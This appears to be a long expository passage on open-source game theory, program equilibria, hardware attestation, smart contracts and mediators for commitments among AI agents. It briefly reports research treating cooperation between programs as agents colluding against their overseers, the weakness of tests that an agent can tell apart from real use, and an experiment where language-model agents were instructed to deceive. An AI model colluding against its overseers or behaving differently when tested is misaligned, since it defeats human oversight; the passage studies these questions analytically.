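The behavior of such programs is easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues gave as an easy exercise a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large enough search limit it defects against every program. A proof that it defects would make "if I cooperate, the other defects"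 trivially true, which would in turn cause it to defect. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code mostly written by language models.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This extra check requires proving that some other proof search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues find that whether two PrudentBots with limited proof lengths cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

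### Cooperating on the result of a simulation

Running the other program is often easier than proving something about it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this for two players with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

Suppose ε is 5 percent. The first program runs a copy of the second, which may run a copy of the first, and so on. Each run has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain has 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so two such programs always cooperate. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates only 5 percent of the time. With Skyrms's payoffs, the defector would average 2.1, compared with 3 for cooperating.

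With ten agents, each program would have to run the other nine. Each simulated program starts nine more simulations unless it contributes outright, so the process is sure to end only if ε, the probability of contributing outright, is at least 8/9, or about 89 percent. Programs that contribute outright at that rate are easy to exploit, because an agent that always keeps its unit would average 2.4, more than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

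Each program could instead simulate one other agent, chosen at random. This works in the ten-agent game because the only punishment is to stop contributing, which doesn't require knowing who defected first. If ε is 1 percent and one agent always keeps its unit, each of the others contributes about 8 percent of the time, and the defector averages about 0.23. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which the punisher does need to know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can take 3 units from one of them and give them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and observes a defection, player 2 may only have been responding to a simulated defection by player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

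### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to let all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. For the ten agents, each program would do the following:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, contribute.
3. Otherwise, simulate all ten programs in *T* earlier rounds, by giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front.
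4. Contribute if everyone contributed in every simulated round, and otherwise keep the unit.

Each simulated program counts fewer numbers than the program that runs it, so the nesting always ends. The result is like a repeated game in which each round leads to another with probability 1 − ε, except that only the final round is real. A simulated program's list does not show whether its round is the final one. An agent that always keeps its unit gets 2.7 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Contributing is better if ε is below about 0.74, which corresponds to the 26 percent chance of another round that grim trigger needed.

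At an ε of 5 percent, there are on average 19 earlier rounds with ten programs to simulate in each, for a total of 190 simulations. But a program that reran a simulation every time another one needed its result would require more than 10 billion billion runs for 19 rounds. Storing the results avoids this repetition. Cooper and colleagues prove that storage keeps the expected running time finite, even when ε is so small that it would otherwise be infinite.

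With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the others could hold it to. If each program has only its own random numbers, they can reach fewer of these payoffs. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The other two can hold the first pirate to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Without shared numbers, each detects a defection separately, so they often fail to do this at the same time, and the first pirate can average more than 10 by defecting at random three-quarters of the time. Separate random numbers are enough to reach all of these payoffs when each player's payoff is a sum of the separate effects of each player's action. The ten-agent game has this form, so full contribution is possible there with or without shared numbers.

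Like the proof-based programs, programs that run one another still work when another agent's code has a changed comment or comes from a different vendor. They can also handle a program too complicated to analyse. But they cannot guarantee that a program never contributes while another keeps its unit, and every owner has to give the others a working copy of its agent to run.

### Disclosing private information on conditions

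An owner may hesitate to share a working copy of an agent because it could reveal more than the agent's strategy. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over a territory. One could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other could attack. It may therefore refuse inspection, and the two countries fight.

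In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a device that reads the other agents' devices and then determines the agent's action and who receives its private information. The second country could then admit inspectors only if the first country's device ruled out an attack on the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in which each agent does at least as well as it could expect to if the others punished it while withholding their own information.

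This could remove the obstacle that Mailath and Postlewaite identified for large groups. In the earlier example with a hundred members, those who wanted the good could pretend not to. Suppose instead that members could withhold their values but not misstate them. The group could then agree to produce the good only if everyone discloses, and divide the cost among those who want it. It would produce the good whenever the good was worth its cost, which raises the chance of producing it from at most 1.6 percent to more than 99.9 percent. The hard part is verifying the values, because an owner could enter a false maximum price in the agent's code.

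DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program, based on Oesterheld's, that works for any number of agents. Copies of the program use a shared random signal to stop simulating at the same moment. With an ε of 1 percent, an agent gains at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by deviating.

Sharing the whole program would reveal the private information before any condition could apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a sealed environment that reports only their decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

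### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Most of today's agents run on neural networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read its weights, but as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. An agent could instead accept a good prediction of that output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read another agent's policy code and respond to it.

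Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. It still scored 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on labels such as "tit for tat". Models had more trouble with strategies that made random choices.

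If an agent reads each of nine other programs with 88 percent accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 32 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of getting all nine right, it would need about 98.8 percent accuracy on each. Models have improved a great deal since this test, but an agent's owner might try to mislead anyone reading its code, and the library's code was not written to mislead.

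Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents, both using the model Kimi K2, write the programs themselves. In each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, describe a new strategy in prose and turn it into Python. The two programs then played ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

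Other agents can inspect the program that the network wrote even if the network itself is opaque, as with Willis and colleagues' strategies. This restores much of what the theory assumes, as long as only the program decides whether to contribute.

### When the weights themselves respond

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies agents whose behaviour depends directly on one another's parameters. In its simplest model, two players each choose a number θ, and a player's probability of cooperating rises with its own θ plus γ times the other's. The coupling γ is how strongly each player responds to the other's number, and when it is zero the players are opaque to each other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own θ in the direction that raises its own payoff.

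They derive the coupling at which this selfish learning starts to favour cooperation. In Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player starts with a 50% chance of cooperating, a small increase in one player's θ makes that player more likely to cooperate, and raises the other's probability of cooperating by γ times as much. The increase raises the first player's expected payoff if 2γ is greater than 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The same calculation for the ten agents gives about 0.26, because an agent gives up 0.7 by contributing and gains 2.7 if the other nine contribute.

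Todorov and colleagues then let the players learn the coupling too, using a small neural network. Players that started above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably do so. A network may therefore be able to represent a cooperative response to another player's parameters without ever learning one. Their analysis covers only symmetric two-player games in which each player has full access to the other's parameters.

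### Seeing only part of the other program

Agents will more often have only partial information about another agent, such as which company made it or how it answered a few test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this in two-player games by giving each program a probability for every program the other player might have submitted, instead of the other program's code.

Partial information about the other player's program provably leaves the equilibrium outcomes of the original game unchanged if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore still defect. Testing an agent on sample cases has the same weakness if the agent can tell the tests from the real interaction, because its owner can then change how it behaves in the real interaction without affecting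 the test results.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with a library of eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removed. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. When the required probability was 80 percent and the signal reflected how the programs behaved, a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection in every equilibrium. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

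| Probability a program required | Transparency needed, signal based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.48 | – |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The table omits the code-based threshold for 80 percent. The sharp jump depends partly on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between the programs as a danger because, in their main application, it represents agents colluding against their overseers.

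### Whether the published code is the code that runs

An owner that can publish one program and run another can make the kind of undetectable swap that defeats cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. In the ten-agent game, it could publish the agreed program, run one that keeps its unit, and collect 2.7. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their own programs in practice.

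Hardware attestation addresses part of the problem. A processor with this feature computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key protected inside the chip. The other agents check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell such processors. The method suits Tennenholtz's exact-copy program particularly well, because that program only checks whether all ten agents' code is identical, and matching fingerprints show this. The fingerprint must also cover any settings or instructions that could change the decision to contribute.

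Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and defences. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel processors, and an owner with such a key could forge a fingerprint for a program the machine isn't running. The owner also has physical possession of the machine and, in this case, a motive to tamper with it. Cryptographic proofs that a particular program produced a particular output don't rely on the chip, but they require a lot of computation for large neural networks.

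Even a genuine fingerprint covers only what happens inside the machine. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict gives the example of two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but a robot's code may output "cooperate" while its arm presses the button for "defect". If the contribution is money, the attested program can hold the only key to the funds, so that its output is itself the payment. With the rate-limited service, an owner could run an attested program that limits its requests and a second, undisclosed one that sends them freely. To prevent this, the service would have to accept requests only from attested programs and limit how many each owner could run.

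## Smart contracts that hold and release commitments

An attested program that holds the only key to its owner's money still runs on the owner's machine. A smart contract runs instead on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep and check, so no single owner can tamper with the contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out that anyone can inspect the state of every contract at any time. Ten agents can therefore check what they are joining and who has already paid.

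A contract can collect monetary contributions directly. For the rate-limited service, contributing means sending no requests on Friday, so the contract can instead hold a deposit of 0.8 from each agent, slightly more than the 0.7 an agent could gain by breaking its commitment.

### A contract for the ten agents

```
members   = the accounts of agents 1 to 10
deposit   = 0.8
paid      = empty list
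defectors = empty list
state     = OPEN

join():
    stop unless state is OPEN and it is before Thursday noon
    stop unless the caller is in members and not in paid
    take the deposit from the caller and add the caller to paid
    if all ten members are in paid:
        state = ACTIVE

report(agent):
    stop unless state is ACTIVE and it is Saturday
    stop unless the caller is the reporter
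    add agent to defectors

withdraw():
    stop unless the caller is in paid and not in defectors
    stop unless (state is OPEN and it is past Thursday noon)
             or (state is ACTIVE and it is Sunday or later)
    remove the caller from paid
    send the deposit to the caller
```

Suppose all ten agents have called `join` by Thursday morning. The tenth payment switches the contract to ACTIVE. On Friday all ten hold back, and on Saturday the reporter names nobody. On Sunday each agent withdraws its 0.8, having gained 2.

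Now suppose agent 10 never pays. At noon on Thursday the contract is still OPEN, so the other nine can immediately take their deposits back. They send their requests as usual on Friday, and everyone gets 0.

In the third case, all ten pay but agent 7 sends its requests anyway. The other nine have already held back by the time anyone notices, so they get 1.7 each. The reporter names agent 7, whose deposit then stays in the contract for good. Agent 7 ends up with 1.9, less than the 2 it would have had by keeping its word, and the other nine get no compensation.

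### Why the agents cannot just exchange signatures

If the agents send one another signed messages instead of using a ledger, a single lost signature will leave some agents thinking the agreement is active and others thinking it has failed. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, analyse the two-party version, known as the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

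If messages can be lost, no exchange of them can guarantee that the two generals either both attack or both hold back, unless neither ever attacks. Suppose some exchange leads both to attack. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. So the last message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message until none are left, but generals who have exchanged no messages have no plan to attack.

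Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to *common knowledge*. Both generals have to know about the attack, each has to know that the other knows, and so on without end. Halpern restates the two theorems behind this in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*: whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge, and if messages can get lost, it never becomes common knowledge that any message has arrived.

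The theorems rule out certainty but allow a high probability of success. If each message independently has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all five of five copies is one in ten billion.

Databases that have to make the same change on several machines use *two-phase commit*, which doesn't require the machines to act at the same moment. A coordinator sends every machine a request to confirm that it can make the change. A machine that replies yes sets aside what it needs and can no longer back out on its own. If they all reply yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and sends it to them. If any machine replies no or doesn't reply in time, the coordinator records a cancellation. Once the decision is recorded, a lost message only causes a delay, because a machine that hasn't received the decision can keep requesting it.

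The coordinator is the weak point. If it crashes after the machines have agreed, they are stuck until it comes back. A company that owns all the machines can at least trust its own coordinator. Among agents with different owners, a dishonest coordinator could tell five of them to go ahead and the other five that the plan was off.

In the contract above, the ledger replaces the coordinator. An agent votes yes by calling `join` and can no longer take back its deposit, and the contract records the decision by switching to ACTIVE. If one computer crashes, the ledger keeps working, and every agent that checks it sees the same decision.

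An agent still has to be able to check the contract. Suppose agent 3 pays its deposit, then loses its connection and has to decide on Friday whether to hold back, without knowing whether the tenth deposit arrived. If it holds back, it gets 2 if the agreement is active and −0.7 if it is not. If it sends its requests, it gets 1.9 if the agreement is active and 0 if it is not. Holding back is better only if agent 3 is at least 87.5 percent sure that the agreement is active. A deposit of 1.4 would lower that threshold to 50 percent.

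### The last minutes before a deadline

A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an interval of 12 seconds between blocks for Ethereum, a large ledger for smart contracts. Space in a block is limited, and when demand is high, the block's producer picks the transactions with the highest tips. A deposit sent just before noon may therefore miss the deadline if the network is busy.

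The deposit may also miss the deadline because someone has paid for the delay. Suppose a saboteur has bribed nine in ten block producers to leave out the tenth deposit. If the agent sends it a minute before noon, five blocks remain, and there is a 59 percent chance that none of them includes it. If the agent sends it an hour before noon, 300 blocks remain, and the deposit is practically certain to get in. The saboteur could be a member if the contract offered a refund bonus larger than the 2 each agent gains from success.

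A defector has a similar motive on Saturday because it saves 0.8 if the report comes too late, which is a reason to give the reporter a whole day, or about 7,200 blocks. The agents should also wait a little after the tenth deposit appears, because the computers that keep the ledger occasionally replace a very recent block.

### Someone has to report the defector

Since the contract cannot see who sent requests on Friday, everything after activation depends on the reporter.

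In *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying AI agents on Ethereum, a client names a single *evaluator* at the start and locks up the payment for a job. After an agent submits its work, only the evaluator can declare the job complete and release the money. The evaluator can be the client, a third party, or another smart contract that checks something like a cryptographic proof. If the evaluator does nothing, the client can reclaim the money after a deadline, and no add-on to the contract can block that refund.

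For the ten agents, the obvious reporter is the company that runs the service, because its logs record who sent what. If the reporter sends no report, the contract treats this as meaning that no one defected. If the reporter fails to report a defection with probability *s*, a defector expects to lose 0.8 × (1 − *s*), which exceeds its gain of 0.7 only if *s* is below 12.5 percent. Under the opposite rule, where everyone loses their deposit if there is no report, ten honest agents would lose 8 units in total whenever the reporter's machine crashed.

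Reporters also make mistakes. If the reporter misjudges an agent with probability *e*, whether the agent cooperated or not, a deposit *d* deters defection only if *d* × (1 − 2*e*) is greater than 0.7. A 5 percent error rate requires a deposit of at least 0.78, so 0.8 is just enough. The minimum rises to 0.88 at 10 percent and 1.17 at 20 percent.

The same factor appears in Schwartzbach (2020), *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, which keeps costs down by using a judge only for disputes. A buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller sends the goods. To dispute the delivery, the buyer must add a deposit equal to the price. The seller can then give in or match the deposit. If the seller matches it, the judge decides who gets the price, and the winner also gets its own deposit back. As long as the judge is right more often than not, honesty pays better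 for both sides by at least the price times (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the judge's error rate. With a price of 100 and an error rate of 10 percent, that minimum margin is 80. Schwartzbach asks for a margin because motives that the model leaves out could outweigh a tiny advantage.

Several judges can be more reliable than one. A Bitcoin Wiki design for dominant assurance contracts uses three arbitrators, any two of whom can decide whether an organiser has produced what it promised. If each arbitrator independently errs in 5 percent of cases, at least two are wrong in 0.7 percent of cases.

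Letting the members judge one another is riskier. If forfeited deposits went to the remaining members, six of the ten agents could accuse the other four and share 3.2 units. The contract above therefore keeps a forfeited deposit, even though the nine victims of a real defection would have a fair claim to it.

### One owner with two accounts

Anyone can open any number of accounts on a public ledger, so an owner can defeat this contract with a second agent, just as it could get around attestation with a second program. The owner signs up an idle agent, which gets its deposit back, and sends its requests through another agent that never signed. If the other nine members hold back, the owner collects 2.7 without breaking any rule.

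A contract that accepted the first ten accounts to register would be even easier to exploit. If four of the ten were idle, the agreement would appear complete with only six units contributed, and each of the six real members would gain 0.8 instead of 2. Larger deposits do not help, because idle accounts always get theirs back.

A registry that gives each agent a number can provide useful evidence of good conduct under that number, but such a record does not show that two numbers belong to different people. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a registry that links each agent's number to an account and a web domain, together with registries for customers' feedback and for independent checks of the agent's work. It leaves users to verify that the domain belongs to the agent. In a later version, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, each registration is a token that its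 holder can transfer, so an agent's number can pass to a new owner.

The service could close the gap by giving each verified customer one allowance and counting traffic from all of the customer's agents against it. The contract would then list customers instead of accounts. But the group would have to rely on the company to identify its customers as well as to report what they do.

### The last agent to pay

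In Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme, agents decide without knowing what the others have done, but if the scheme runs on a public ledger, they can see each deposit as it is made.

When the agents choose in secret, everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. But if they pay one after another in full view, the tenth agent will pay once the other nine have, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. The ninth can foresee this and pays as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so no agent has to guess whether the others will pay.

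However, the tenth agent also learns that only its deposit is missing, so it can hold out for a side payment. The agents could conceal their decisions with a *commit-reveal* scheme, in which each agent posts a scrambled version of its decision that it cannot change, then unscrambles it once everyone has posted. *ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025), a standard for agreements among agents, suggests using this scheme or encryption when an agreement would reveal the agents' strategy. Every agent would have to deposit the same sum at the first step, whether or not it meant to join, or the payment would reveal its decision. An agent that disliked what the others had revealed could also refuse to unscramble its own decision, so it would have to lose money for refusing too.

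### Locked money and code that nobody can fix

Locking up a deposit of 0.8 units from Wednesday to Sunday costs an agent less than 0.0005 units in lost interest, at a rate of 5 percent a year. Locking it up for a year would cost 0.04 units. The amount locked up matters more than the interest, since an agent with a hundred such agreements has 80 units tied up at once.

A deposit that backs several promises may not cover them all. Under *ERC-8210*, a draft standard for agents' guarantees, each agent has a collateral account in which every unit is either available, locked behind a particular commitment or already paid out. If the account cannot cover an approved claim in full, the contract pays nothing until it can. ERC-8001 leaves deposits to optional add-ons, and Bryan warns that a participant can sign conflicting agreements. For example, one of ten agents that sign an agreement may have promised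 the same computing time to someone else.

The deposit also has to hold its value. If the agents make it in a currency that falls by more than 12.5 percent before Friday, the deposit of 0.8 will be worth less than 0.7, and defecting becomes profitable again. Stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency, reduce this risk.

Bugs in a smart contract can also let deposits be stolen or get stuck. In 2016 an attacker drained about $60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The contract sent out money before it updated its records, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. In the ten-agent contract, `withdraw` removes the caller from the list before sending the deposit, and swapping those two lines would allow the same attack. Each agent also withdraws its own deposit, because if the contract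 refunded all ten in one transaction, a single account that rejected its payment could block the refund for everyone.

Ethereum's developers and users undid the DAO theft by changing the ledger, and those who objected kept using the old version as Ethereum Classic. A group of ten agents cannot expect the same to be done for them. They could give someone the power to amend their contract, but that person could then change the terms after everyone had paid. For that reason, Crapis and colleagues advise against add-ons that their makers can alter mid-job.

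A mathematical proof that the code does what its designers specified would have caught the DAO bug. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that such a proof may still miss the problem that players can deploy contracts of their own.

### The first agent to commit

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-player game. The second player has a coin and can give it to the first or keep it. The first player can then set off a nuclear explosion that destroys them both. Without contracts, the second player keeps the coin, because the first would never carry out a threat to set off the explosion. But if the first player can deploy a contract that automatically sets off the explosion unless the second gives up the coin, the second hands it over.

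Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a contract as a decision to give up some of one's own later moves. When only one player can deploy a contract, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits first and the others respond. When two players can, the first contract can depend on what the second one contains. The first player could announce that it will set off the explosion if the other deploys a contract that refuses to hand over the coin. It can demand one exact text and punish anything else, much as Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies, so the player doesn't need to work out what the other contract would do. Going first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract.

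The ten-agent contract, as written, resists this. Landis and Schwartzbach observe that no contract can profitably change an equilibrium that is already every player's favorite outcome. With a deposit of 0.8, a lone defector gets 1.9, so no agent can get more than the 2 that each receives under full cooperation.

But that is true only if the agents cannot pay one another, and a ledger makes payments easy. Suppose agent 1 moves first and deploys a side contract with these terms:

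- It will pay agent 1's deposit only if each of the other nine agents sends agent 1 a payment of 1.9.
- It will return these payments unless all nine arrive and the ten-agent agreement takes effect.
- It will never pay the deposit if any other agent deploys a demand of its own.

Each of the other nine agents gets 0.1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If they care only about their payoffs, they all accept, and agent 1 ends up with 19.1 of the total gain of 20. If the nine can sign a new agreement without agent 1, they can get 1.7 each instead. The measures that stop nine agents from going ahead without a refuser therefore also remove their alternative to accepting agent 1's demand.

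Side contracts can disrupt much simpler deals. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published designs for selling goods. In one, for digital items, buyer and seller both leave deposits, and the contract itself can check whether the seller sent the right file. Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the buyer's deposit is 20. The seller commits to sending the file only if the buyer has committed to disputing it. The file is genuine, so the dispute fails and the buyer loses the deposit. The buyer still agrees because it gains 20 instead of nothing. The seller gains nothing by doing this, but the model assumes that a player with two equally good options picks the one that is worse for the other side.

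Schwartzbach's design with the fallible judge is safe from this attack. The judge might wrongly side with a buyer who raises a false dispute, so the seller does not want to provoke one.

In a third case, users compete for space in Ethereum's blocks. One user can deploy a contract that secures its own place in the next block at almost no cost and makes the others draw lots for the remaining space, so the block producers lose the tips. The others accept because the contract will bid in the usual way if they refuse, and most of them do better in a lottery than in a bidding war. The attack works if the highest values users place on a transaction are not too far above the middle ones.

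Checking a contract for weaknesses of this kind is manageable for two players who can see each other's moves. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the best contract is computationally infeasible in general, and Landis and Schwartzbach show that the check is also intractable with more than two players. A group of ten therefore can't rely on a general test to determine whether its contract is safe, though it may be able to prove that a simple design is.

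### Pledges on Bitcoin and Ethereum

The oldest working example is an assurance contract in Bitcoin, which needs no program to hold the money. A Bitcoin transaction lists the coins it spends and the payments it makes, and it is invalid if the payments exceed the coins. Each backer signs a transaction that pays the organiser the full target but spends only that backer's coins. The Bitcoin Wiki describes a signature option that covers the signer's own coins and allows others to add theirs. The organiser can't collect any pledge until the combined pledges reach the target, and then one transaction collects them all. Ten agents could each pledge one unit towards a payment of ten, which would go through only once all ten had signed.

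Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, built a crowdfunding application called Lighthouse on this principle. He described it in CoinDesk's *New Decentralized Crowdfunding Platform Could Reshape Bitcoin Landscape* in May 2014 and released it in January 2015. Brave New Coin's *Lighthouse Tackles Decentralized Crowdfunding* notes that it had no middleman and charged no fees.

A backer can cancel such a pledge by spending the coins elsewhere first. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) proposes an extension of Bitcoin's scripting language that would hold pledges until the deadline, which protects the organiser better. Hearn had also suggested using pledges to pay miners, who produce Bitcoin's blocks, for keeping the network secure. Nolan (2015) objected on a developers' mailing list that miners could turn the pledges into donations. If someone pledges 0.1 bitcoin towards a payment of 50, a miner who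 will receive the 50 can put in the missing 49.9, get it straight back and keep the 0.1. The ten-agent contract avoids this because it checks that each listed member has paid instead of adding up the money.

Crowdfunding later moved to Ethereum as well, and *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (2024) gives the platforms WeiFund and Starbase as examples. Ethereum charges for every step of a computation, so the formula for a refund bonus affects how much the contract costs to run. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* that Zubrickas's bonus doesn't depend on when a person pledges, so everyone may wait until the end. An earlier solution took timing into account but needed a lot of computation and was hard to explain to lay people. They propose three simpler formulas and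 identify the one that costs least to run as a smart contract.

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Y. Narahari, 2016) proposes rewarding contributors who bring in others. If the contributors were software agents, this would need a reliable check on identity, because an owner could otherwise earn rewards by referring its own second account.

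### Payment and identity standards for AI agents

Agents can already pay for things on their own. The most widely used standard, x402, builds a payment into an ordinary web request, so a program can buy data or computing time when it requests them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 and has handed it to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members, including Google, Visa and Mastercard.

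TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?*, published in September 2026, counts 198.9 million x402 payments on three ledgers since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, or an average of 26 cents each. The number of payments is a poor measure of how many agents are trading, because a payment between two accounts with the same owner looks like any other.

Other standards deal with authority. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, is working on how users delegate tasks and payments to agents, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says the aim is to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. A group could use such a record to confirm that an agent has its owner's permission to sign and pay, which a signature alone does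 not show. Developers have also deployed the ERC-8004 agent registry, which Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* documents for users of Base, a ledger built on top of Ethereum.

None of this makes one agent's payment depend on nine others. ERC-8183 has a client and a provider, and x402 has a buyer and a seller. ERC-8001 comes closest to the Thursday text. One agent posts a proposal that names every participant and an expiry time, and each participant signs an acceptance. Once all of them have accepted, anyone can trigger the agreed action, provided no acceptance has expired. If the action is to collect one unit from each of ten agents, all ten payments go through in a single transaction or none does.

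The standard omits thresholds and deposits, so it can't penalise an agent that signs and then misbehaves off the ledger. The proposer also has an advantage because it can cancel at any time before the action takes place. A proposal for the Stacks ledger would adopt the same rule that every party must accept.

No unanimity contract among AI agents appears to be in real use yet. Bryan reports on a developers' forum that a version of ERC-8001 runs on a test network, where the money has no value. In the demonstration, a game player proposes a trade and a software-controlled character accepts it. Bryan added a daily spending limit that applies even when every party has agreed, so that an attacker who controls an agent could take one day's budget but not the owner's whole account. At the time of the report, the contract had not yet had a security audit or launched with real money.

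## Mediators and contracts that AI agents choose themselves

A smart contract can hold a deposit for each of the ten agents, but on Friday each agent still decides for itself whether to send its requests. The agents could hand over that decision too. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study a *mediator*, a reliable third party that acts for the agents who ask it to. It follows a fixed plan that can depend on who has delegated, and it has no power over an agent that prefers to act for itself. For the ten agents, the plan could be:

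- If all ten agents delegate, contribute for all of them.
- If fewer delegate, keep the units of those that did.

Delegating is weakly dominant, as signing the Thursday text was. This is because if any agent stays out, the mediator keeps the units of those who delegated on their behalf, as they would have done themselves. The plan is a unanimity-conditioned commitment that a third party carries out.

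The mediator makes the contributions itself, so no agent can sign and then default, and the group needs no deposits or reporter. For the rate-limited service, the agents would have to send all their requests through the mediator, and an owner with a second account could still bypass it. The agents also have to trust the mediator. An agent would gain 0.7 if it could bribe the mediator to hold back that agent's unit while contributing the other nine.

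Dixit and Olson's objection still applies. A mediator has no stake in the outcome and no reason to depart from its plan. But if one of ten agents refuses, the other nine could switch to another mediator whose plan requires only nine.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups that deviate together. Strategies that are stable against every such group rarely exist in ordinary games, but mediators make them possible in many more games. The ten agents don't need a mediator designed to deter such groups, because no group of them can make all its members better off by refusing together.

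### Payments tied to actions

In research on AI agents, a *contract* often means a rule that sets payments between agents based on their actions but leaves them free to choose those actions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a defector has to pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each lose 1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

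The ten agents could agree that anyone who keeps its unit pays 0.8, divided equally among the other nine. This deters defection just as the deposit of 0.8 did. The smart contract kept a forfeited deposit, but this payment goes to the other agents, so if one agent defects, the nine that cooperated each end up with about 1.79 instead of 1.7.

Once this contract is in force, no agent's choice depends on what the others do. The unanimity condition matters only at signing. Without it, an agent could refuse to sign, owe nothing, and still collect 2.7 from the nine that signed.

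Payments also let agents reach agreements that they could not reach by committing to actions alone. Christoffersen and colleagues simulate an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars at a merge. The ambulance loses 100 for every moment of delay and each car loses 1. The cars gain nothing by holding back, so they would reject any plan that only fixed how everyone drives, but they will hold back if the ambulance pays them.

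### Why separate promises to pay can fail

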